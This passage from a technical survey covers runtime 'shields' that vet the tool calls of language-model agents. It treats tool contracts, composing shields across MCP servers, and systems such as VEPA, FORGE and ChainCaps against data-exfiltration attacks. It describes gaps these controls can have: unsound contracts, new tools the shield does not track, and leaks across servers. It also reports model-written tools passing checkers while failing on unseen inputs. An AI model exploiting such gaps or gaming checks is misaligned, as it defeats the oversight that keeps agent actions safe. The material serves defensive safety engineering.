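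The proof also requires the shield to have access to the current state. If a tool has several possible effects, the shield may have to check which one occurred, for instance by asking the server for its list of open links. Without that check, it has to track every state the agent might be in and permit only calls that are safe in all of them. There may be no such call, because the only safe call in one state may be unsafe in another. In the link example there always is one, since `revoke_link` is safe in all three winning states.

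### Binding `share_folder`

Suppose the agent has its three usual tools and the server adds `share_folder`, which opens a public link. The table shows what the shield does with the new tool under four contracts.

| Contract | In N | In L2 | In L1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {opens}, correct | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked | The rule holds |
| {opens, closes, neither}, too broad | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked | The rule holds |
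| {neither}, too narrow | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked | After a call in N, two reads break the rule |
| {closes}, wrong | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | A call in L1 breaks the rule at once |

With the contract {neither}, the shield makes the same decisions about `share_folder` as it does with the correct contract. It goes wrong only on later calls. An engineer who tested only whether the shield permits `share_folder` in each state would therefore miss the mistake.

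The broad contract causes no unnecessary blocking here. "Opens" is the worst of the three effects, and `share_folder` really has it, so a shield that tracks the worst case ends up in the correct state. Unnecessary blocking occurs when the rule forbids something outright. Suppose the agent must also never delete a shared file, and the engineer adds an effect "deletes" that leads from every state to X. A contract that lists all four effects now makes the shield block `share_folder` in every state, although the tool deletes nothing. With the contract {opens}, the shield's decisions stay the same.

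### Unknown quantities

In robotics, the unknown is often a number rather than a list of effects. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that start out restrictive and permit more as they learn such numbers. In one example, a train must stop before a point e on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u between −B and A, but the train accelerates at θu + φ, and nobody knows θ and φ in advance.

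An expert writes the specification of the shield, which separates

- *constants*, which the agent knows, such as B;
- *unknowns*, here θ and φ;
- *bounds* on the unknowns, here a lower bound θ_min, an upper bound θ_max and an upper bound φ_max.

The shield may use the bounds but not the unknowns. Whatever the true values are, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least b = θ_min·B − φ_max. A train at position x with speed v can therefore still stop in time if

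b > 0 and x + v²/(2b) ≤ e.

This condition is the *invariant*, and it has the same role as the winning region. The shield permits an acceleration only if the condition will still hold at the end of the control cycle, even in the worst case the bounds allow.

If B is 1 m/s², θ_min is 1, and the shield's upper bound on φ, φ_max, is 0.5 m/s², a train moving at 20 m/s must begin to brake 400 meters before e. If measurements lower φ_max to 0.1 m/s², the train can wait until it is 222 meters from e.

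The expert proves the shield safe once, before deployment, for all values of the bounds together. The framework generates the statements to prove:

1. The invariant implies that the train is safe.
2. If the invariant holds, it still holds after any permitted action and the train's response to it.
3. At least one action is always permitted.
4. Tightening a bound never turns a state that satisfies the invariant into one that doesn't.
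5. Every formula for calculating a new bound from measurements is valid.

The fourth statement makes it safe to change the bounds while the train is moving. It corresponds to the earlier result that an edit which only removes possible outcomes never shrinks the winning region.

At runtime, an inference module tightens the bounds from noisy measurements. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the module averages n independent measurements of the same quantity, then

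average + z·σ/√n

is an upper bound on the true value, except with a small probability ε. The factor z depends on ε, and for ε = 10⁻⁸ it is about 5.6. Each such calculation spends its ε from a fixed safety budget. When the budget is too low for another calculation, the module skips it and keeps the old bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is then safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the initial budget.

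In another version of the train example, the track's slope varies, so a measurement from elsewhere on the line is less informative. The specification limits how quickly the slope can change, and the module adds an allowance that grows with distance. Using only nearby measurements keeps the allowance small, but using many reduces the noise. A learned policy decides which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. A bad policy wastes the budget but can't break the guarantee, because the policy isn't given the measured values and so can't pick the favorable ones. The module also uses each measurement in at most one control cycle.

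Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains, a robot that must find a bridge in the dark, and an aircraft that must avoid another aircraft. The table compares the average rewards after training with no shield, with a shield with fixed bounds, and with the adaptive shield. The last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

| Task | No shield | Fixed bounds | Adaptive | Crashes without a shield |
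|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

No agent crashed under either kind of shield, during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. With fixed bounds, the robot never learned to cross the river. The shields added less than 15% to the training time. The proofs of 27 of the 32 statements were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user of the proof assistant could prove each of the others in under an hour.

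The guarantee holds only if the real system matches its specification in everything except the unknowns. For a language-model agent, the method would suit an unknown quantity such as the time `revoke_link` takes to act, if the rule were stated in minutes. It is much less suited to narrowing a tool contract. Suppose `read_file` has the contract {opens, neither}, and the shield then observes 1,000 reads that open no link. If every read had the same independent chance of opening one, we could say with 99.9% confidence only that the chance is below about 0.7%, but the safety game requires it to be zero. A server's operator can also change the code after those 1,000 reads, whereas the unknowns in a train's specification keep their values for the whole run.

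The aircraft task is the closest to the situation with tools because its unknown is a yes-or-no question, whether the other aircraft follows the standard avoidance procedure. The shield treats that aircraft as an adversary until it has enough evidence of compliance, then permits gentler maneuvers. This works because the specification defines how a compliant aircraft behaves. A tool's user would need a similar promise from the server's operator about how the tool behaves, and some way to enforce it.

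### Rules about data values

The link rule depends only on whether a link is open. Many rules for agents instead involve amounts, dates or sizes, and a finite list of effects can't hold a separate entry for every number. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to such rules. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses rules about sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "next". Its basic statements are true-or-false variables, but the extended logic also allows comparisons such as y ≤ x, where x and y are integers, real numbers or other data.

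Their running example has two rules. The environment picks a number x at each step, and the agent answers with a number y.

- If x is below 10, the agent's next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, the agent's present y must be at most x.

Suppose the environment picks 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers are fine. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. Only 10 satisfies both, so the shield replaces the agent's 11 with 10.

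To build the shield, the method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable. It sorts the infinitely many values of x into finitely many classes by which combinations of true and false the agent can still achieve. An ordinary algorithm then solves the resulting finite game. At runtime, the shield finds the class of the actual x and checks whether the agent's y gives a permitted combination. If it doesn't, the shield uses a solver to find a y that does. The solver can look for the permitted value closest to the agent's original choice.

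Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the shielded system obeys the rule with any agent. Their method works for kinds of data in which an algorithm can decide a certain class of formulas, including integers with addition and comparison. Engineers can build the shield from the whole winning region, which makes it interfere less, or from a single winning strategy, which is faster to compute but makes the shield override some harmless answers. A rule may also be impossible to enforce, and *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses how to explain why.

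For a new tool, the contract would connect arguments to variables. Suppose a rule limits how long a public link may last, depending on how sensitive the file is, where x is the limit in minutes and y is the duration the agent requests. If a new tool, `share_folder`, has an argument `expires_in`, the engineer binds that argument to y, and the shield can enforce the limit without being synthesized again. Each comparison uses values from a single step, so a rule about a running total, such as a daily spending cap, needs another component to supply the total as an input.

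### Fixed vocabularies for language-model agents

Two systems from 2026 apply a similar idea to language-model agents. Both use rules about general properties of tool calls, which calls to a new tool could share. Neither system looks ahead, so neither is a shield in the sense used here.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) represents every call or message as a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The possible values of each field are fixed in advance. The data field, for example, can be public or confidential. A rule might refuse any call or message that sends confidential data to an external recipient. If the server adds a new tool, `share_folder`, the same rule applies to any call to it whose record has those two values.

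The fields stay fixed while the rules change. After each batch of events, VEPA receives feedback on some of its decisions, and a language model proposes edits to the rules. A deterministic checker rejects malformed rules and any pair that would give opposite answers to the same event. For each rule that passes, VEPA counts the cases the rule would have decided correctly and incorrectly, and activates it only when a cautious estimate of its error rate is below a set limit. For example, with no prior information and a limit of 10% at 95% confidence, a rule would need 28 correct cases and no incorrect ones.

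On three safety benchmarks, the active rules eventually covered about 80%, 89% and 88% of new events. VEPA scored 0.81 and 0.76 on two of the benchmarks, where 1 means every event was correctly allowed or refused. The best alternative scored 0.02 and 0.09 lower, respectively, on the same events. On a stream that mixed all three benchmarks, VEPA scored about 0.86, and removing the checker lowered its score by 0.13. These are good results for a guardrail that learns, but a score of 0.81 still means many wrong decisions.

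The weak point for new tools is the language model that fills in the fields. Nguyen and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only what happens after this step. The model writes "unknown" when it can't determine a value, and a rule about external recipients doesn't apply to an unknown recipient. If no other rule applies, VEPA leaves the decision to a fallback, such as a language model acting as judge. When information is missing, a sound contract instead includes every effect the tool might have.

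*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a system that keeps its rules fixed and records events in a detailed graph. The graph contains messages, tool calls and results, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule denies any action that sends something outside the organization and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Datalog can follow such dependencies through any number of intermediate steps. Before each action, FORGE derives all the facts that follow from the graph and the rules. A "deny" overrides an "allow", and if FORGE derives neither, it applies a default chosen by the engineer.

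| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts of secret data in 5 attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorized queries to a drug database in 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The agents without FORGE relied on written instructions or a simpler defense. In the customer-service tests, a typical decision took less than a millisecond. The loss of ordinary AgentDojo tasks shows how much strict rules can limit an agent that has to act on what it reads.

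FORGE guarantees that its rules hold if it intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are correct. The second condition is close to the soundness condition for contracts, and a new tool can easily violate it. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if nobody has recorded that `share_folder` sends data outside, FORGE treats the call as internal, just as a shield would with the contract {neither}. Setting the default to "deny" avoids this unless an "allow" rule is broad enough to cover the new tool. Rules that name specific tools can also miss new ones. In the data-theft test, the rule that tracks untrusted input names `send_email` directly, so it would not cover a new tool that also sends messages.

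The next table shows what each approach holds fixed and what it lets vary. Corsi and colleagues' dynamic shields let the safety rule itself vary.

| Approach | Open until runtime | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Effects and contracts | Which effects each tool can have | The states, the effects and the rule |
| Feng and colleagues | The bounds on unknown quantities | The form of the model, the rule and the proof |
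| Rodríguez and colleagues | The data values | The variables, the kind of data and the rule |
| VEPA | The rules | The fields and their possible values |
| FORGE | The recorded events and facts | The kinds of facts and the rules |

### Effects that the vocabulary leaves out

Suppose the server adds `schedule_link`, which opens a public link one hour after the call. "Neither" is the wrong effect for this tool because the link will appear without any further call, perhaps while the shield's recorded state is N. "Opens" is also wrong, because the agent could call `revoke_link` straight away and the link would still appear. The model has no state for a link that is scheduled but not yet open, so no contract over these three effects is sound, not even one that lists all three.

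A *worst-case contract*, which lists every effect in the vocabulary, is therefore safe only if the vocabulary covers everything relevant to the rule. The engineer can ensure this by adding a catch-all effect, "other", that leads from every state to X. A tool whose contract includes "other" is blocked in every state, which amounts to default-deny. To let the agent use `schedule_link`, someone would have to add the missing state and effect to the model and recompute the shield.

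The vocabulary doesn't have to describe everything a tool does. A tool that translates text fits the label "neither" if it can't affect links. It is harder to notice when a tool fits none of the three labels, because a person or language model forced to pick one will tend to pick the nearest.

### How many tools come with usable information

A system that gives a worst-case contract to every undocumented tool is safe, but it blocks all of those tools if the vocabulary contains an effect that the rule forbids outright. How much this matters depends on how many tools are undocumented.

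MCP lets a server attach four optional safety annotations to a tool, indicating whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 locally installed servers at random and started each one once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 servers that ran had 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no safety annotations. Servers annotated either all of their tools or none. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so a study of popular servers would underestimate the share of tools without them.

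The sample covers one type of package, which made up less than a third of the registry. Annotations were even rarer in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), where 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) had any.

Remote servers set the annotations more often, but many of these annotations give little information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on the remote servers in the official registry. The hint about destructive effects was present for 65.8% of the tools, but it is meaningless for a tool marked as read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools had a hint that applied, and just 3.1% were marked as destructive. Excluding one publisher lowers the share of tools with both the read-only mark and a meaningless hint from 52.8% to 26.0%.

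Even accurate and complete annotations wouldn't provide a contract for the link example. An accurate read-only mark would justify {neither}, but no annotation distinguishes a tool that opens a public link from one that closes it, so the engineer would still have to learn which it is from the description or the code. Descriptions are a risky source, and one server can have several wrong ones. When Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code, they found at least three mismatched tools on 183 of the 2,214 servers. An engineer who finds one wrong description should therefore check the server's other tools before relying on their contracts.

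### Tools that agents write themselves

An agent that writes a tool can also write its contract, and may run the tool a few times to check that the contract is right. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give a reason not to rely on such checks. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write tools while working through sequences of data-processing and numerical tasks. They then ran 222 of these tools on inputs the model had never seen, and 215 (96.8%) didn't give a single correct answer.

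Programs written by hand passed all of the tests, as did one tool that the model wrote, so the tests were passable. The faulty tools mostly ran without obvious trouble but returned wrong values. During the tasks, a checker tested only each task's final answer, so a tool could pass by handling the one input that the task needed. In a separate trial with a larger model, a session scored 0.95 out of 1 while relying on a decoder that failed on every unseen input.

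The exact percentage is probably a poor guide to current models, and the tests checked for wrong answers, not undeclared side effects. A decoder that returns nonsense still satisfies the contract {neither} if it changes nothing. But a contract, too, has to hold for untested inputs.

A shield often doesn't need a contract for a tool that the agent wrote. Suppose the agent writes `publish_report`, which calls `open_link` and then `read_file` twice. Calling it from N breaks the link rule, although the agent might describe it as {opens}. If the tool runs in a sandbox and can reach the file-sharing server only through the shield, the shield can check each of the three calls separately. It permits `open_link` and the first read, and blocks the second read until the agent has revoked the link.

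## Can a shield be assembled from parts as tools arrive?

When a user connects a second server, the first server's tools usually keep working as before, so discarding their shield seems wasteful. An engineer could compute a small shield for the new tools and join it to the old one. If the two shields cover different rules, a call has to satisfy both, so the joint shield permits only what both permit. The same method would block every call if the shields cover different tools, because neither shield permits the other's tools.

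### One shield per rule

Corsi and colleagues build their dynamic shields from one part per rule. Their test case is a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. They divide the area around it into grid cells, and each cell gives a simple rule: stay out of this cell. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, any combination of which may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations. Their method needs only 400:

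1. Before deployment, compute a maximally permissive shield for each simple rule.
2. At runtime, take the shields for the rules that currently apply, and permit only the actions that all of them permit.
3. Remove every state that has no permitted action left, block every action that could lead to a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes.

The third step is necessary because two rules can each permit an action in some state without both permitting the same one. Suppose the usual link rule, which makes the agent revoke a public link within two calls of opening it, is combined with a new rule that requires at least two `read_file` calls before the link is revoked, so that the agent checks it has shared the right version. The shield for each rule alone permits `open_link`. But once the agent has opened a link and read the file once, the link rule permits only `revoke_link`, which the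 new rule blocks. If the shield were built with only the first two steps, the agent would be stuck in this state with an open link. The third step removes this state, then the state just after opening, so the finished shield blocks `open_link`.

Corsi and colleagues prove that a nonblocking controller obeys both rules exactly when it permits nothing outside the intersection. The largest nonblocking part of the intersection is therefore the same shield a full computation for both rules would produce. Finding it from the intersection takes less time because the intersection already excludes many transitions.

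On a personal computer, the preparation took a little over 3 minutes for the coarsest of three grids and 19 minutes for the finest, with about half of that time spent building the model. The researchers tested the shields on 70 randomly generated navigation problems. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was almost always faster than computing the shield from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid. The robot never hit an obstacle, as the proof implies, but it sometimes got stuck.

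The method would suit a language-model agent whose rules change, for example when an administrator adds one. But the theorem assumes that the actions and their effects stay fixed, so it doesn't cover new tools. A shield computed before `share_folder` existed never permits it, so any intersection that includes this shield blocks the tool in every state, which is again default-deny.

### Parts that tolerate a missing tool

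A related method copes with tools that disappear. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe *strategy templates*, which capture many winning strategies at once by putting conditions on individual moves:

- the agent must never make certain moves;
- it may make certain others only finitely often;
- if it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep making at least one move from a given group.

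For a pure safety rule, a template contains only forbidden moves and permits the same actions as a maximally permissive shield. A template's other two conditions cover progress rules, such as "keep checking the inbox", which a safety game can't express.

Templates for several rules can be combined by applying all their conditions together. A template can also remain usable after a move is lost. Suppose the agent has to keep making one of two moves and has always chosen the same one. If that move becomes unavailable, the template still allows the other, so the game doesn't have to be solved again. If both become unavailable, the game must be solved again.

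The method can miss solutions in principle, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games that Anand, Nayak and Schmuck tried. When rules were added one at a time, its advantage over an existing solver grew with the number of rules. However, it only handles the removal of moves, not the addition of new ones.

### Joining the shields of two servers

The definition of the safety game is enough to work out what happens when tools arrive. Suppose two servers offer the tool sets A₁ and A₂, and a single model covers both, with the same states, safe states and uncontrollable events. Let W₁ be the winning region for A₁ alone and P₁(q) the calls that its shield permits in state q, with P₁(q) empty outside W₁. Define W₂ and P₂ in the same way for A₂. The simplest joint shield permits the union

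P₁(q) ∪ P₂(q).

This shield is safe. Every call that P₁ permits keeps the system in W₁, and every call that P₂ permits keeps it in W₂. Uncontrollable events can't take the system out of either region. The system therefore stays in W₁ ∪ W₂, where every state is safe and at least one of the two shields always permits a call.

But the union can be too strict. Suppose a file server offers `open_link` and `read_file`, and a separate link server offers `revoke_link`. With the file server alone, an open link would stay open, so the winning region is {N} and the shield blocks `open_link`. The link server's shield permits `revoke_link` everywhere and does not restrict the other tools. The union therefore still blocks `open_link`, even though the agent now has the tools it needs to share files safely.

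The engineer can fix this by keeping the two winning regions and recomputing only the permissions:

P′(q) = { a ∈ A₁ ∪ A₂ : T(q, a) ⊆ W₁ ∪ W₂ }.

This takes one pass over the model instead of repeated rounds. It is safe because W₁ ∪ W₂ is self-sustaining: every state in it has an action that keeps the agent in the set. In the example, W₁ ∪ W₂ is {N, L2, L1}, and the new permissions match those of the original shield.

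| State | Union of the two shields | Recomputed permissions |
|---|---|---|
| N | `read_file`, `revoke_link` | All three tools |
| L2 | `revoke_link` | All three tools |
| L1 | `revoke_link` | `revoke_link` |

Even the recomputed permissions can miss safe behavior, because the true winning region for all the tools may be larger than W₁ ∪ W₂. Suppose an agent must hold a database lock during a long migration, and the lock lapses unless the agent's next call renews it. One server offers `renew_a` and another offers `renew_b`, but neither server accepts two renewals in a row. The agent can keep the lock forever by alternating between the two tools, but with only one of them it loses the lock by the second attempt. W₁ and W₂ are therefore both empty, as is their union, so no method that only joins the finished regions can find this alternating strategy. The engineer has to run the algorithm on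 both tool lists together, though it can skip any states already in W₁ or W₂, since adding tools never shrinks a winning region.

All this assumes that the new server adds no uncontrollable events, which could shrink W₁.

The union also works only for worst-case guarantees. Suppose a rule allows a 5% risk of harm, and two servers each offer a tool that the agent may call once, at a 4% risk. Each shield permits its own tool, but an agent that uses both runs a risk of 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes a way to build probabilistic shields from small pieces, checking safety again after each piece is added. The result depends strongly on the order in which the pieces are added, so with tools, the first server to connect could use up the whole risk allowance.

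### Flows between servers

A server's developers are likely to model only their own tools. Suppose a records server reads private customer data, a website server posts to a public page, and the rule is that no private data may appear on the page. The records server's shield allows every read because its model includes no way to post, and the website server's shield allows every post because its model includes no private data. Joining the two shields therefore lets the agent read a customer's record and then publish it, since neither shield tracks whether data from a read ends up in a post.

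It would be enough to add one piece of shared state to both models, recording whether the agent has read private data yet. The website server's shield then permits posting only before the first private read, the records server's shield permits reading at any time, and their union enforces the rule. But someone has to know that this fact matters and record it from the start, perhaps before the website server has connected.

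Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of the problem. If a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities at once, an agent with only one of them is safe but becomes unsafe when it gains the other. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities together. These were ordinary steps, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

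Spera proposes listing the smallest unsafe combinations in advance and checking each new set of tools against the list. Compiling the list can be very slow, but the check is fast. The check is stricter than a shield needs, because it rejects any set of tools that could reach the forbidden outcome if nothing blocked them. It would keep the website server from connecting at all, whereas a shield with the right state can admit both servers and block only the posts that follow a private read.

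Engineers can also make local shields conservative enough to need no shared state. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example with two agents that can each move from 0 to 1, where only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent sees only its own position, a shield might allow it to move to 1 because that is safe whenever the other agent is at 0, and then both could move to 1. Brorholt et al. therefore count a local state as safe only if every global state that matches it is safe, which rules out 1 for both agents. Applied to the two servers, this rule would block both private reads and public posts, since either could be part of a leak.

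Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, track the missing state at runtime. Their system sits between the agent and its MCP servers and attaches a *budget* to every piece of data: the set of places to which the agent may still send it. When a tool t turns inputs x₁, …, xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is an upper limit declared for the tool. A summary that draws on a salary spreadsheet and public news can go only where the salaries may go. The system can't see which words in the model's context influenced a later call, so it also limits later calls by the budget of everything the model has read. As a result, one private record can block public posts for the rest of a task. Resetting this limit between tasks cut false alarms on difficult harmless scenarios from 45% to 20%.

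Adding a new tool to this scheme requires no new synthesis, only a *manifest* that declares where the tool can send data and what its Pass limit is. Without one, the system looks for keywords in the tool's name and description and blocks suspicious destinations. In one test, the keyword search found every tool that sends data somewhere, but it also flagged many that don't.

On 56 attack tasks, Jiang and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%. The agents still completed at least 96% of 26 harmless tasks. Most of the remaining leaks went through scripts and shell commands that the system couldn't inspect. The quality of the manifests mattered far more than the choice of model. In a separate test, the system blocked 100% of attacks with expert-written manifests, 90.9% with checklist-based ones, and only 27.3% with naive ones. The naive manifests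 also halved the completion of harmless tasks. The budgets compose well, but each new tool still needs a careful and honest description.

### Shields that rely on each other

*Assume-guarantee* reasoning is another way to combine local shields. An engineer proves that one part is safe if the other parts meet certain conditions, and then proves that they meet them.

Brorholt and colleagues apply this to a line of cars. Each agent controls one car and sees only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 meters. No shield exists for a middle car on its own, because the car behind might ram it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer keep the required gap to the car ahead. A shield does exist if the middle car can assume that the car behind never hits it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

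The researchers put the agents in a fixed order, and each agent may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order, so the first assumes nothing. This prevents circular reasoning. Without the order, two file servers that can each revoke a link might have shields that both let the agent leave the link open, each on the assumption that the other shield will force a revocation. Each proof would be correct given its assumption, but the link would stay open.

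Computing separate shields can be much faster than computing a single one. The researchers tried to compute a single shield for a line of three cars and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 meters, the single shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the original 200-meter maximum, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. For a chemical plant with ten production units, the separate shields took less than a second. The researchers wrote the guarantees by hand and call finding good ones "an art".

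For tools, the natural order is the order of arrival. The shield for a new server could rely on everything that the connected servers' shields already guarantee, and no old shield would have to change. This works only if the new tools don't change the state that the old shields track. If `share_folder` opens links without the old shields detecting it, the old proofs no longer hold, because their models contained no such call. The old shields therefore depend on the new tools, at least not to interfere.

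The order of arrival also causes trouble in the link example. If the file server connects first, its shield can't rely on a `revoke_link` that arrives later, so `open_link` stays blocked. To unblock it, the engineer has to move the link server to the front of the order and recompute the file server's shield. If the link server later disconnects, the proof for every shield that relied on it no longer holds.

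### Checking all the promises together

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents rely on each other in a circle. What they call a contract is a list of obligations, one per agent, that together imply the overall rule. (A tool contract, in contrast, describes the effects of a single tool.)

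Their algorithm adds a monitor to the model for each obligation, to record whether an agent has broken it. It then removes states in rounds, like the algorithm for an ordinary shield, but with a stricter test. A state survives only if each agent can be given a non-empty list of permitted actions such that every combination of choices from these lists leads to a surviving state. The circularity does no harm because the algorithm checks that the shields can enforce all the obligations at the same time, instead of assuming any of them.

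If two agents must avoid only the combination (1, 1), a contract that requires one to choose 0 lets the other choose 1.

Adalat and colleagues tested six tasks, and in three of them no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third walks through, and the third must always have a way back. Independent shields can't guarantee this, because either helper might step off its plate. A contract that obliges both helpers to stay until the third agent reaches its goal solves the problem. But good contracts can be rare. For a line of cars, the search considered 12,001 candidates and only 22 passed.

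This approach is less suited to tools that arrive one at a time. The search finishes before the agents start, and they may switch contracts only between episodes. A new server would add an obligation to the list, and someone would have to check the whole list again, because the proof covers all the shields at once even though they work separately at runtime.

Both methods also deal with the fact that the cars and robots act at the same time and can't see everything the others do. Many language-model agents don't have this difficulty. If one agent makes one call at a time through one shield, that shield can track the full state, and separate parts are useful mainly when the full model is too large. Separate parts matter more when several agents share an account but each has its own shield.

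Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, use assume-guarantee shields for a panel of language-model agents that answer questions together. The proof has three parts: each agent keeps its guarantee if its assumptions hold, the guarantees together imply all the assumptions, and they also imply the overall rule. The proof requires the agents to proceed in synchronized rounds, which would not accommodate servers that change on their own schedule. The shields also check steps of reasoning, not tool calls.

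### What a new server's operator can promise

Each of these methods needs someone to vouch for the new server, though that assurance could come with the software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes building tools from modules that ship with their own guarantees, which an engineer can combine to derive the assumptions for a whole deployment. The paper also notes that a proof connects a system only to a model of it, so someone still has to establish that the model matches the real world. For example, a proof that an agent recorded a payment within its budget does not show that the payment service charged no extra fee.

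Writing down who is responsible for what also helps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the environment must supply, such as valid authorization data from a policy service, from what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the authorized limit. A monitor can then distinguish a broken assumption from a violation by the agent. An engineer can use this to identify which server to distrust, but only after the assumption has failed.

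A promise is most credible if the client can enforce it without trusting the operator. Clients can often enforce promises about what a server will not do this way, but not promises that something will work.

| Promise | Can the client enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The server never opens public links | Yes, if it can reach the account only through an access token that can't create links |
| It sends data only to listed destinations | Yes for a local server, with network restrictions; no for a remote one |
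| It does nothing between calls | Partly for a local server, by isolating it; no for a remote one |
| `revoke_link` always works | No |

The last promise makes `open_link` safe in the example, but hosted servers often stop working. An engineer should therefore be cautious about letting an existing shield rely on a newly added tool for a call that has to succeed.

It may be better to change the tool that creates the danger. If the rule were stated in minutes and `open_link` created only links that expire automatically, the agent could obey the rule without `revoke_link`. The file server's operator would still have to make the expiry work, but the shield would no longer depend on a second server staying online.

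## What does it cost to compute the shield again?

Before a shield can make full use of a new tool, someone has to update its model and compute the winning region again. This work has four parts:

- describing the tool, by stating every state to which a call can lead;
- revising the safety rule, if it doesn't yet cover what the tool does;
- building the safety game, by listing the transitions for every state and tool;
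- solving the game, to find the winning region and the permitted calls.

A computer can build and solve the game without help, but an engineer or a language model has to use judgment to describe the tool and revise the rule. A mistake in either step can invalidate the shield's guarantee.

### Solving the game

The simplest algorithm checks every remaining state in every round, which is slow if each round removes only one state. A faster version counts the calls that are still safe in each state. When it removes a state, it crosses out every call that might lead there and lowers the counts. It then removes any state whose count is now zero. It follows each transition at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of transitions.

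Suppose a model has 200 states and 50 tools, and each call has 4 possible outcomes. The game has 200 × 50 × 4 = 40,000 transitions. The simple algorithm may go through all of them up to 200 times, which takes 8 million steps, while the counting version takes about 40,000 steps. A new tool adds 200 × 4 = 800 transitions.

Now suppose the rule also depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has read private data. Each fact can double the number of states, so ten facts can multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The next table assumes a program processes ten million transitions a second.

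| Added yes-or-no variables | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40,000 | 0.004 seconds |
| 10 | 204,800 | 41 million | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 210 million | 42 billion | 70 minutes |
| 30 | 215 billion | 43 trillion | 50 days |

In this example, adding one variable adds as much computation as adding fifty tools. Many combinations of variable values may never occur, and some solvers save time by storing large sets of states as compact formulas. This often helps, but the worst case remains exponential.

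Choosing the state variables carefully is therefore worthwhile. A shield can enforce the link rule with four states, N, L2, L1 and X. If it instead remembered the agent's last two calls, it would have to track 2,500 possible pairs for 50 tools.

Control engineers have a similar problem with continuous quantities, which they divide into a grid of cells before solving the game. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that circles around an obstacle. On a coarse grid over x and y coordinates, the algorithm removed every cell, so no shield existed on that grid. A coarse grid was enough when the system was described by angle and radius, because the algorithm then removed only the obstacle. In three case studies, changing the coordinates made synthesis faster by several orders of magnitude.

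### Translating the rule

If the engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a program first has to translate it into states that record what the rule still requires. This can take far more computation than solving the game. If a formula has n parts, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of parts that may still have to be satisfied. The program may have to keep track of several of these combinations at once, and there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) sets of combinations, or about 4 billion for n = 5.

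Practical rules usually stay far below this limit. A rule that one call must come before another needs only two or three states. But combining rules multiplies their state counts, so ten independent rules with three states each can need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

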